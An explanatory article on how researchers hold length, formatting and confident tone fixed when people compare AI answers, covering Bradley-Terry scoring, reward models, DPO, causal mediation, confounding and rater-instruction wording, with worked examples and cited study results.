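# Holding length, formatting and confident tone fixed when people judge AI outputs

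## How people judge AI outputs, and what else sways them

Developers ask people to judge the answers of AI language models to find out which model is better and to train models to give better answers. The usual method is the pairwise comparison, in which a person (the rater) sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Whatever quality a study sets out to measure, an answer can also win because it is longer, has tidy headings and bullet points, or sounds sure of itself. Researchers have several ways of holding such features fixed so that votes reflect the quality they want to measure.

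### One comparison task

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name, run by the French government, where anyone can compare language models. A visitor types a prompt on any subject, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the answer they prefer. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Hiding the names until then is a control that keeps raters from favoring an answer because it came from a famous company.

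Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, works in much the same way on a larger scale. In 2026 it counted more than 82 million votes. Votes cast after the reveal do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site asks for comparisons instead of scores because, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Chatbot Arena*, so many different people would never share one grading standard, but anybody can pick the better of two responses. A voter who cannot decide can keep chatting, or press "tie" or "both are bad".

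Companies that train models also pay raters to do this work under written instructions, and some give them a finer scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows an eight-step scale, from a strong preference for the first answer to a strong preference for the second, though developers often reduce the result to a win or loss before they train on it. Lambert also points out that the winning answer only has to be better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

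People's judgments also depend on the question they are asked. The two public sites ask voters which answer they prefer, but a study can ask something narrower. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of raters score the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria mattered to them. A second group marked, yes or no, whether each answer contained particular errors, such as factual mistakes.

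### From votes to scores

A collection of votes is a long list of wins and losses. To turn it into scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each competitor has a score s, and the chance that A beats B depends on the gap between their scores:

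P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.0, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is 0.73, so A should win 73% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2.0 gives 88%, and a gap of 3.0 gives 95%.

The same result can be expressed as odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Each extra point of score multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so a score gap of 1.0 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73 to 27. Leaderboards usually rescale scores so that a gap of 400 rating points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, a score gap of 1.0 is about 174 points.

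The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so a score means nothing by itself. The model also assumes that one ranking can account for all the votes. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

### What the votes are used for

The most visible use is ranking the language models themselves. Each model gets one score that summarizes its results across all its comparisons, and the site publishes the ranked list.

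The second use is training a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score for that answer. Now the competitors are single answers, and the reward model has to score answers that no rater has ever seen. It learns from the pairs that raters have judged. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity, the loss:

loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

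where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.0 above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 1.31, and training corrects the model more strongly.

Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, which is the language model that will talk to users. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability that the policy assigns to high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

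It is also possible to train the policy on the votes directly, with no separate reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It keeps a frozen copy of the language model for reference and uses the policy's departure from that copy as the score:

score(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it, and β is a constant that the developer sets. These scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula like any others. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 6. The gap between their scores is then 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1.0, so the chosen answer again has a predicted 73% chance of winning. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns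 a reward this way, without anyone building a reward model.

### Nuisance attributes

A nuisance attribute is a feature of an answer that affects the rater's judgement but that the study is not meant to measure. Test designers have an older term, construct-irrelevant variance, for the resulting differences in scores that come from something other than the quality being tested.

Take an invented example. Someone asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep. The first answer is one line: "About a week, I think, as long as they stay in the fridge." The second looks like this:

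> **How long hard-boiled eggs keep**
>
> - **Shelf life:** Hard-boiled eggs keep for one week.
> - **Storage:** They must stay in the fridge for the whole week.
>
> You can be certain that they keep for one week in the fridge.

Both answers give the same advice, but the second is nearly three times as long, adds a heading, bullets and bold text, and expresses certainty where the first hedges. If most raters pick the second, we can't tell from the votes alone which of those differences swayed them.

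Length and formatting are easy to measure. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, count the headers, list items, bold phrases, code blocks and emoji in each answer, and measure its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). Confident tone is harder to measure because no simple count captures it. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of people rate how assertive each answer was, from 1 to 5.

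Even careful raters can be swayed by surface features such as layout, mostly because noticing them takes less effort than checking facts. Hosking and colleagues argue that raters look for shortcuts, and so rely more on surface properties than on those that take effort to verify. The agreement between raters in their data fits this explanation. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal, which is obvious at a glance, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

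The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the rater's reasons, so anything that consistently sways votes affects the scores. If two models are equally accurate but one wins 60% of the votes because it writes longer answers, the formula scores that model 0.4 higher, or about 70 points on a leaderboard. Readers of the leaderboard will then take the wordier model for the more accurate one. The same bias can affect training, because a reward model that learns from such votes will score a longer answer about 0.4 higher even when it is no more accurate, which pushes the policy towards longer answers. Lambert gives roughly this explanation for why models are wordy after RLHF, saying that many users like long, complete answers and that training follows the average rater.

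### When the same attribute is part of the answer

Whether length is a nuisance depends on the question raters are asked. If they are asked which of the two egg answers is more accurate, the right response is a tie, and a rater who picks the second has counted its presentation as evidence of accuracy. But if they are asked which answer they would rather read, one rater may prefer the layout and another the one-liner, and neither preference needs correcting.

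People care about length, formatting and tone for their own sake. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a 2026 study of what people reward in AI responses, 32% of participants praised detail in their own words and 12% praised brevity. A prompt can also make an attribute a requirement. If the user asks for fifty words, a two-hundred-word answer fails, and Hosking and colleagues count a missed length or formatting requirement as an error.

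Votes on which answer people prefer can mislead if they are read as votes on which answer is better. In medicine, that mistake could do real harm. *Preferred, Not Safer*, a 2026 study of clinical answers, found that the winning answers were systematically longer and that answers with higher preference scores tended to do worse on safety criteria.

Length often comes with content. An explanation that covers one more exception, for example, is both longer and better. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that adjusting for length can remove real quality along with the bias. Whether to adjust depends partly on whether length is a confounder, which influences both the attribute under study and the vote, or a mediator, through which better content affects the vote. Statistics alone will not settle this. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who built the adjustment for Arena's ranking, concede in *Disentangling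 style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

### Four places to control an attribute

Once a researcher has decided that an attribute is a nuisance, there are four places to deal with it.

- In the question, the researcher changes what raters have to judge, for instance by asking about accuracy alone or telling them to disregard length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a 2026 tutorial on using language models as raters, suggests a length-neutral instruction of this sort.
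- In the pairs, the researcher changes the answers, so that the two on show already agree in length, layout or tone. The researchers behind *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated new answers with an instruction to land within 2% of a set word count.
- In the analysis, the answers and votes stay as they are, and the researcher changes the statistical model. Li and colleagues add terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for the differences in length and formatting between the two answers.
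- In training, the developer changes what the reward model or the policy learns from the votes. The method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds constructed comparisons to the natural ones, with the aim of a reward that depends only on the attributes that make an answer good.

The question and the pairs are both part of elicitation, the collection of judgements, which covers how the question is worded, which answers are shown and how they appear. The other two are applied afterwards, to whatever votes exist. In practice, the choice among the four often depends on what people can control rather than on which option is best. A researcher who downloads a published set of votes can no longer change the question or the pairs. An arena can reword its question, but it has little control over the pairs because visitors write their own prompts and see whatever the models produce.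 A company that pays its own raters and trains its own models can use all four.

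## Deciding what to hold fixed, as a causal question

Before choosing where to control length, a researcher has to decide what "hold length fixed" means. It could mean asking how people would vote if length didn't influence them, if the writer had left out the padding, or if an editor had cut the longer answer to the length of the shorter one. The same two answers can have a different win rate in each case. These are causal questions because each is about what would happen if something changed, and nobody can answer them from vote counts without assumptions about what causes what.

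### From content to length to vote

Researchers draw such assumptions as a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it affects directly. An arrow runs from the content of an answer, meaning its facts and reasoning, to the vote, because raters want useful facts. Another runs from content to length, because facts take words to state. A third runs from length to the vote, because raters tend to favor longer answers whatever is in them. Content therefore affects the vote both directly and through length, which is a mediator on the second path.

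Length has other causes too. Some models restate the question before they answer it and close with a summary, so the diagram needs an arrow from the model's writing habits to length. It also needs arrows from the user, because someone who asks for a thorough explanation gets more content and more words, and probably already likes long answers.

Whether something is a confounder depends on which attribute is under study. In a study of how much length sways votes, content is a confounder. Extra facts lengthen an answer and also win votes directly, so a plain comparison of long and short answers would attribute some of the facts' effect to length. In a study of how much content matters, the words that state the facts are a mediator, because content affects votes through them. But if the models that know more also pad more, padding is a source of confounding, because the votes it wins look like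 votes for knowledge. A word count includes both kinds of words, so within a single study length can be partly a mediator and partly a source of confounding.

Published diagrams disagree for this reason. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) draws length as a confounder that misleads the reward model, while *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an unwanted mediator. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) divides each answer into content and length and lets the two affect each other. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) gives some support to the mediator view, at least when language models are the judges, because it traces the effect of length mainly to the information that longer answers carry.

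### Total effect and controlled direct effect

The total effect of a change in an answer is the whole change in judgement that it causes, through every path. The controlled direct effect is the change in judgement that it causes while a mediator, such as length, stays at a set value. In the notation of Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, X is the cause, Y the outcome and Z the mediator, and x* and x are the values of the cause before and after the change:

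total effect = E(Y_x) − E(Y_x*)

controlled direct effect at z = E(Y_xz) − E(Y_x*z)

E stands for an average. Y_x is the outcome when we set the cause to x and let the mediator respond, and Y_xz is the outcome when we set the cause to x and the mediator to z.

Pearl illustrates the difference between total and direct effects with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. A health service needs the total effect to predict what the drug will do for people who keep taking aspirin as they do now. It needs the controlled direct effect of the drug, with aspirin and without it, to decide whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment. In a study of AI answers, extra content corresponds to the drug and extra words to the aspirin. A company needs the total effect to predict which answer its users will choose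 as written, while a researcher needs the direct effect to find out whether raters reward content for its own sake.

Adjusting for length out of habit can therefore spoil a study. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, advises as a general rule against controlling for variables determined after the treatment when estimating its effect. Length is determined after the writer has chosen the content, so controlling for it removes part of the content's effect. This is a mistake when estimating the total effect of content, but it is necessary when estimating the direct effect.

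Some mediators are guesses the rater makes. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, studied experiments in which people choose between invented political candidates. When a profile gives a candidate's race but not their party, American respondents guess the party from the race, so the experiment estimates the total effect of race, including any effect through those guesses. When the profile gives both, the experiment estimates a controlled direct effect of race. Subtracting one estimate from the other does not generally isolate the effect that runs through party, because the difference also includes any interaction between race and party. To isolate that effect, Aklin and colleagues had a separate group guess each candidate's party, but they still needed assumptions that randomization cannot guarantee. In their data,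 race had a strong effect through party, whereas the effect of political experience was mostly direct.

Raters of AI answers probably make similar guesses, for instance that a confident answer is accurate. If a study shows a fact-checker's verdict beside each answer, raters no longer need to guess accuracy from tone, so the study measures a different effect of tone than it would without the verdict.

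### Two more facts and a hundred more words

Suppose that each useful fact in an answer raises the log-odds of a vote (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.3, and each word raises them by 0.004. Answer A has two more useful facts than answer B and is 100 words longer. Of those extra words, 60 state the two facts and 40 are padding. The log-odds that A wins are 2 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.004 = 1.0, which makes its chance 73%. Here is what happens to that figure under three ways of dealing with length:

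| What changes | Log-odds for A | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 73% |
| Someone cuts the 40 words of padding | 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84 | 70% |
| Length stops affecting the vote | 0.6 | 65% |
| Someone cuts A to B's length, at the cost of one fact | 0.3 | 57% |

The 73% figure measures how often people choose A over B when the outputs are left as they are. It reflects the total effect of replacing B with A, including the effect of padding. A company choosing between two models for its product may need only this figure.

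A would get 70% if it said the same things without the padding. If the padding comes from the model's habits and not from the facts, this figure also captures the total effect of the two facts, since they keep the 60 words they need. Calculating it doesn't require holding any answer's length fixed. Pearl makes the same point about a manufacturer that reformulates its drug so that it no longer causes headaches. Patients will still have headaches for other reasons, so the manufacturer has disabled one causal path without setting a variable to zero.

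Epidemiologists use a related idea called separable effects, splitting a treatment into components that work through different paths. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) uses the example of a cigarette, which divides into nicotine and everything else. An answer's extra words similarly divide into those that state facts and those that don't. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) explains that separable effects are attractive because they require no intervention on the intermediate variable, which here is the word count.

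The **65%** figure corresponds to the controlled direct effect, which here means raters' preference for A's content, leaving length aside. It suits a study of whether raters recognize better content, but it may describe a pair of outputs that no one will ever read, because including A's extra facts takes more words.

If A had to fit B's word count, 57% of people would choose it over B. To reach that length, the editor removes the padding, still has 60 words to cut, tightens the prose and finally removes a fact. The 57% is a fair forecast for a product with a strict word limit, but it is too low as a measure of how much raters value A's content, because the edit changed that content.

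An editor could also have made the lengths equal by adding 100 words of padding to B. If padding affects votes only through length, A would then win 65% of the time, so two pairs that both "match in length" give different results, 65% and 57%. Epidemiologists have argued over the same problem with body weight. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts Hernán and Taubman's view that the effect of having a given body mass index is ill-defined until someone specifies how people reach it, since exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently. The article resists that view, partly because it would stop epidemiologists from treating obesity as a cause. Specifying the change is easier with text, because a researcher can describe the edit.

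Even the controlled direct effect, measured in percentage points, depends on the length difference being held fixed. When the answers are equally long, the two facts raise A's chance from 50% to 65%, a gain of 15 points. When A is 100 words longer both with and without the facts, they raise it from 60% to 73%, a gain of 13. The gain in log-odds is 0.6 in both cases, but only because a fact has the same value in a long answer as in a short one under the invented formula. Real raters may care less about one more fact in an answer that is already long. If so, the researcher has to state the length at which the comparison holds.

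### What votes must satisfy to support a causal claim

Nobody knows the true values of a fact and a word in advance, so researchers have to estimate them from votes. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats each comparison like a medical trial. The treatment is the prompt and its two answers, and the outcome is the vote. Each rater has a potential outcome for every possible treatment, which is the vote they would cast if they saw it. Researchers observe votes only on the comparisons that raters saw, and have to infer the rest. Three assumptions are enough to make this inference work.

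- **Consistency.** The vote on record is the vote that this rater would cast whenever they received this comparison. For two exact texts that is nearly automatic. It gets harder when a label covers several versions of a treatment, as *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* illustrates with "starting breastfeeding", which may mean a few weeks or many months, with or without a bottle. "A hundred words longer" has the same problem, because the words might be examples, warnings or repetition.
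- **Unconfoundedness.** Which comparison a rater receives has nothing to do with how they would vote on any given comparison. Random assignment secures this.
- **Overlap.** Every comparison of interest has some chance of appearing in the data.

Under these assumptions, the average vote that people would cast on a comparison equals the average vote of those who saw it:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

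The left side is the average potential vote L on prompt x with answers y and y′, and the right side is an average that a researcher can compute from data.

Overlap cannot literally hold for text, because almost no possible answer will ever appear in a study. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that votes depend on a limited set of latent features, such as correctness, completeness, length and tone, which no one has labelled in the data. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of features. For example, the data must include some answers that are complete and short, and some that are incomplete and long.

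That assumption fails if the list leaves out a feature that affects votes. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, found that estimates of one feature's effect become biased when the researcher describes the rest of the text poorly. Researchers can instead let correlated features vary together. *Text-Transport* (2023) defines the natural effect of an attribute this way, so the natural effect of optimism includes some of the effect of the positive emotion that usually comes with it. By the same logic, the natural effect of a confident tone would include the effect of whatever usually accompanies confidence, such as the absence of caveats. A study of tone should say whether it estimates the natural effect or the isolated one.

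Weak overlap harms reward models well before overlap fails altogether. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers with scores for several qualities. They generated votes by a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs in which the correlation between the two qualities was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The reward models received the texts and votes but not the scores. On new pairs like those in training, accuracy fell only from 69.3% at zero correlation to 67.6% at 0.9. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

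Only those conflicting pairs show how much each quality counts. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, half of all pairs conflict when the correlation is zero, but only 14% do when it is 0.9. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so about 28% of pairs would conflict. Length and completeness are probably correlated in much the same way, so a large collection of votes may contain few pairs that can separate their effects.

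### When raters write their own prompts

On public comparison sites, the person who votes also wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this can break unconfoundedness. In their example, medical experts ask about specialist topics, get detailed answers full of jargon, and prefer such answers because of their profession. Other users ask simpler questions and may not share that preference. If experts' prompts also produce the largest gaps in length between the two answers, an estimate of how length affects votes will rest mostly on experts' votes. Applying that estimate to other users will overstate how much they like long answers.

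Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examined the problem with HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons in which raters judged which answer was more helpful in one part and which was more harmless in the other. The two parts also have different prompts, because the people writing them wanted help in one and were trying to provoke harmful answers in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels so that every pair was labelled for both objectives. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar control how often a rater's objective matched the type of prompt. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with the match ranging from 50%, where the type of prompt doesn't predict the objective, to 100%, as in the original data.

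They trained three reward models on each set, and all three received the rater's objective. The base model took it as an additional input. The two-headed model computed a shared description of the answer and scored it separately for each objective. The adversarial model added a network trained to predict the objective from the shared description, and training penalized descriptions that made the prediction easy. The table gives the models' accuracy on mismatched pairs, such as a helpfulness verdict on a prompt meant to provoke harm. Random guessing would score 50%.

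| Match between objective and prompt type in training | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model helped most at 80%, where it beat the base model by 4.6 points. At 100% it did slightly worse than the base model because its training data contained no mismatched pairs. Meanwhile, accuracy on matched pairs rose as the confounding got worse, from 60.9% to 64.1% for the base model and from 66.3% to 68.4% for the adversarial one. A developer who tested only on matched pairs would have thought the most confounded data were the best.

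The experiment was easier than real life in one respect, because the reward models received each rater's objective, which an arena usually does not know. It also did not test length directly, since the confounder was the rater's objective. But a preference for long answers could be linked in the same way to the prompts people write.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly allocating prompts and answers across a representative group of raters as the gold standard for data collection. Where that is impossible, they suggest asking raters for short reasons and recording some information about them, so that an analyst can adjust for their objectives. They also recommend generating two answers to the same prompt that differ in one feature, and focusing on comparisons where the reward model's predictions are least certain. Their results support breaking the link between raters' objectives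 and prompts, but they did not test whether written reasons would help. Random allocation also means that raters judge answers to questions they would never have asked, and they may not know what a good answer looks like.

### How choosing equal-length pairs can bias the sample

A researcher with a large set of votes might keep only the pairs whose answers happen to be equally long. Even though no answers are edited, this can distort the comparison because length is a common effect of facts and padding. When two answers are equally long and one has more facts, the other usually has more padding.

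Statisticians call a common effect like this a collider. Selecting cases by a collider's value creates an association between its causes, and *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) counts both this selection and statistical adjustment as sources of collider bias. Suppose again that each fact takes 30 words. If A has two more facts than B and the same length, B has 60 more words of padding. If raters also dislike padding in itself, by 0.005 in log-odds per word, A gains 0.3 on top of the 0.6 that its facts earn, and wins 71% of the time instead of 65%. If the padding is instead friendly chat that raters enjoy by the same amount, A wins only 57% of the time.

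A researcher who wants the direct effect intends to block the path through length, so not every change that results from controlling for length is an error. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) formalizes this distinction for linear models by separating the bias due to blocking mediated paths from the bias that other mechanisms add. In the example, the link between facts and padding adds bias of the second, unwanted kind. One remedy is to measure padding as well as length.

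Keeping only pairs of equal length can also change the mix of prompts a study covers. Suppose half of an arena's prompts ask for a fact and half for an explanation, and the two answers are equally long in 80% of factual pairs but only 10% of explanation pairs. Factual prompts then make up 89% of the matched sample. If A, at equal length, would win 50% of factual comparisons and 70% of explanations, its average over the arena's prompts is 60%, but the matched sample gives 52%, which is a sound estimate only for the matched sample's own mix of prompts. *A framework for causal inference* (2020), discussing a similar problem in medical studies, describes the switch to a better-matched subgroup as moving the goalpost. Weighting the matched pairs back to the arena's original mix would correct the estimate if enough explanation pairs remain.

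### What votes alone cannot show

Everything so far assumes that someone has decided which attributes are a nuisance. Votes cannot determine this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this point. It describes a person by what they want and by a "planner", the process that turns wants into behavior, with all its biases. For any behavior and any set of wants, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the wants and produce the behavior anyway.

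Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior doesn't show what they want, because one of the simplest is that they want exactly what they do and make no mistakes. Votes raise the same problem. An effect of 0.004 per word fits a rater who values detail just as well as one who doesn't care about detail but takes length as a sign of effort, and more votes of the same kind would not distinguish the two. Termignon and colleagues encounter this problem on the French government's site, where they find the bias towards longer and more confident answers "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference".

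An experiment can settle a narrower question, whether length affects votes or merely accompanies something that does. *RRM* (2024) proves that ordinary reward-model training cannot always distinguish the two cases. In one of the paper's examples, 80% of winning answers are longer, so a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting tokens. A researcher can write each answer with and without padding, assign the versions at random, and compare the votes. If padding wins votes, length or something else in the padding has an effect. The experiment doesn't show whether length should affect votes.

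Deciding what to hold fixed takes a judgement about what the votes are for. The wording of the question often supplies that judgement, but raters can supply it too. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when others are acting irrationally, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that nuisance features make it much easier to learn the wrong reward, and suggested asking people which features matter where possible.

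Methods for training reward models build the judgement in as an assumption, and each assumption has cases where it fails:

- Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, treat cues that do not depend on the prompt as shortcuts. That is reasonable for flattery, but clear grammar doesn't depend on the prompt either, and it makes an answer better.
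- The theory behind *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* requires that no spurious attribute be an effect of a genuine one. In the two-facts example that could hold for the 40 words of padding. It does not hold for total length, because the facts themselves account for 60 of the words.
- Kim and colleagues assume that when two answers are about equally long, any remaining preference reflects the quality of their content. If one of them has bullet points or sounds surer of itself, the assumption may be false.

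### Choosing the quantity before collecting data

A researcher can settle most of these matters on paper before anyone votes.

1. Write down the decision that the result will inform. Choosing a model for a product usually calls for the total effect, and testing whether raters notice better content calls for a direct effect.
2. Draw the diagram, with arrows for the content, the model's habits and the person who writes the prompts. Include anything that raters are likely to guess from what they see.
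3. Decide which attributes are a nuisance for this decision, and give the reason. Where an attribute is partly a nuisance, split it, as with padding and the words that state facts.
4. Describe the change in terms an editor could follow. "Cut the padding and keep every fact" and "cut to 150 words, dropping facts if necessary" are different studies. For a controlled direct effect, state the length at which the comparison holds.
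5. Name the prompts and raters that the result should apply to, and assign prompts at random if the raters would otherwise write their own. If they must write their own, ask what they were looking for.
6. Run a small pilot and count the pairs in which the attributes pull apart, such as a shorter answer with more facts. If there are hardly any, have such pairs written, or choose a quantity that does not require separating the attributes.

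## Wording and presenting the question

A researcher can leave both answers unchanged and alter only the question or the way the answers are presented. This takes little effort and avoids the risk of removing facts when shortening an answer. But it relies on the rater to ignore a feature such as length, imagine that the answers match on it, or judge it separately from content.

### Telling raters to ignore length

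The simplest version adds a few sentences to the instructions:

> Which answer is more useful? Do not count length for or against either one. Extra words can improve an answer only by adding information.

Without the last sentence, some raters would probably disregard the extra facts along with the extra words.

To follow an instruction to ignore length, a rater has to notice that length is swaying them, know by how much, and correct by exactly that amount. In the earlier example, answer A has two more useful facts than B and is 100 words longer. A perfect correction would lower A's win rate from 73% to 65%. Raters who removed only half the effect of length would pick A 69% of the time. Raters who overcorrected, penalizing A by 0.002 in log-odds for each extra word, would pick it 60% of the time. All of these raters might sincerely believe they had ignored length.

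No published experiment seems to test an "ignore length" instruction on people rating AI answers. In the nearest test, *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), two language models compared generated interviews under the instruction "Do not consider conversation length as a factor". Longer interviews did very slightly worse, but interviews with longer individual turns did better, and that effect was stronger. The researchers conclude that the instruction counteracts the usual preference for long texts. That seems too strong, because they analyzed only judgments made with the instruction in place. The result for individual turns is still a useful warning that a judge can disregard length in one form and respond to it in another.

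Some evidence about human raters comes from essay scoring, where readers give handwritten essays higher scores than the same essays in print. One suggested reason is that handwriting looks longer and so suggests more effort. In one small experiment, trainers told readers about the discrepancy and asked them to apply the same criteria to both formats, and the gap shrank by about 25%. The printed essays were also double-spaced to look longer, so the training alone can't explain the reduction. A later experiment eliminated the gap with fuller training, which explained the causes and had readers practice on essays in both formats. Researchers who want raters to ignore length should probably have them practice on examples rather than rely on a sentence in the instructions.

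It also helps to remove instructions that could lead raters to reward length or formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which studied the influence of structure, jargon, length and flattery, told participants to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses". This was presumably meant to encourage careful reading, but a rater could easily take it to mean that formatting should count. The phrase "level of detail" is also risky, because a preference for longer text is to be expected when that is one of the scoring criteria, as Wu and Aji (2023) say in *Style Over Substance*.

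To find out whether an instruction works, a researcher can borrow a check that *Judging the Judges* (2026) applies to language models. It uses two kinds of pairs. In a padded pair, the longer answer elaborates on the shorter one without adding any facts. In a cut pair, the longer answer really is more complete. Together they distinguish a taste for length from a taste for quality:

| What sways the judge | Padded pair | Cut pair |
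|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Picks the longer answer | Picks the longer answer |
| Quality alone | Calls a tie or picks the shorter answer | Picks the longer answer |
| Neither | Has no preference | Picks at random |

Three of the language models favored padding, scoring between 0.24 and 0.44 on a measure where zero means no preference. They also picked the more complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs where one answer had content removed, so they could still recognize quality.

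The same pairs could be used to test human raters by giving the instruction to only half of them. If the instruction works, those raters will stop preferring padded answers but still prefer complete ones. If both preferences weaken, they are disregarding content too.

Such a test can take hundreds or thousands of votes. Suppose an answer padded with 100 extra words wins 60% of votes under the ordinary wording. With about 400 votes under each wording, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting the effect of an instruction that removes this preference entirely, at the usual 5% significance level. If the instruction only halves the preference, the same chance of detection requires about 1,600 votes under each wording. Both figures assume that votes are independent, so a study with many votes from each rater will usually need more.

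### Supposing that both answers are equally long

Instead of asking raters to overlook a difference in length, a researcher can ask them to imagine it away:

> Suppose that both answers had been equally long. Which would you have preferred?

Asking raters to imagine that the answers are equally long leaves them to decide how the lengths became equal, even though it looks like a direct request for the controlled direct effect. In the two-facts example, A's win rate was 65% with padding added to B, and 57% with A cut to B's length. Raters may also imagine B using the extra room for three more facts, at 30 words each. B would then have one more fact than A, and A's win rate would fall to 43%. The average over all raters depends on how many of them imagined each version, which we can't tell from the votes.

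More specific wording helps, such as "Suppose someone had cut the first answer to 150 words, keeping as many of its facts as would fit." But the rater then has to edit the answer in their head, so it may be easier to make the edit and show them the result.

Even a perfectly clear supposition can leave other beliefs uncontrolled. Political scientists know this problem from surveys about imaginary situations. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the requirement a name. Two versions of a question are information equivalent if they differ only in what people believe about the factor under study, and leave people's beliefs about the background the same. In symbols, for every person i:

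B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0)

Z is the version of the question that a person receives, and B is what they then believe about the background. Randomly assigning Z doesn't guarantee that B is independent of Z, because people draw conclusions from what they read.

In their main experiment, Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support an attack on an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then asked about details the description left out, such as the country's region, wealth and religion ten years earlier. These questions were placebo tests, since both groups should have given the same answers if only beliefs about democracy had changed. In the basic version, the answers differed on all ten background features. People who read "democracy" were more likely to picture a rich,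 mostly Christian country that traded with the United States, because many real democracies are like that.

The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Asking people to think abstractly.** Some participants read that the situation was general and not about a specific country in the news. This made little difference.
- **Stating background facts.** Some participants also learned about the country's alliances, trade and military strength. Differences in belief shrank for alliances and trade, and for closely related matters such as joint military exercises, though they rarely vanished. Large differences remained for region, wealth, religion, race and oil.
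- **Describing an accident.** Some participants read that an assassin had shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president survived and so did democracy. In the other the president died and the army took over. Because chance decided the outcome, people had less reason to infer anything else from it, and this worked best.

Dafoe and colleagues did not study AI answers, so applying their results to the equal-length question is an inference. Telling raters to suppose equal length should equalize their beliefs about the answers' length, and perhaps about a close correlate such as reading time. It probably won't change what they have already concluded from seeing the longer answer, for instance that its writer knew more or took more trouble, because the supposition gives them no reason to revise those conclusions.

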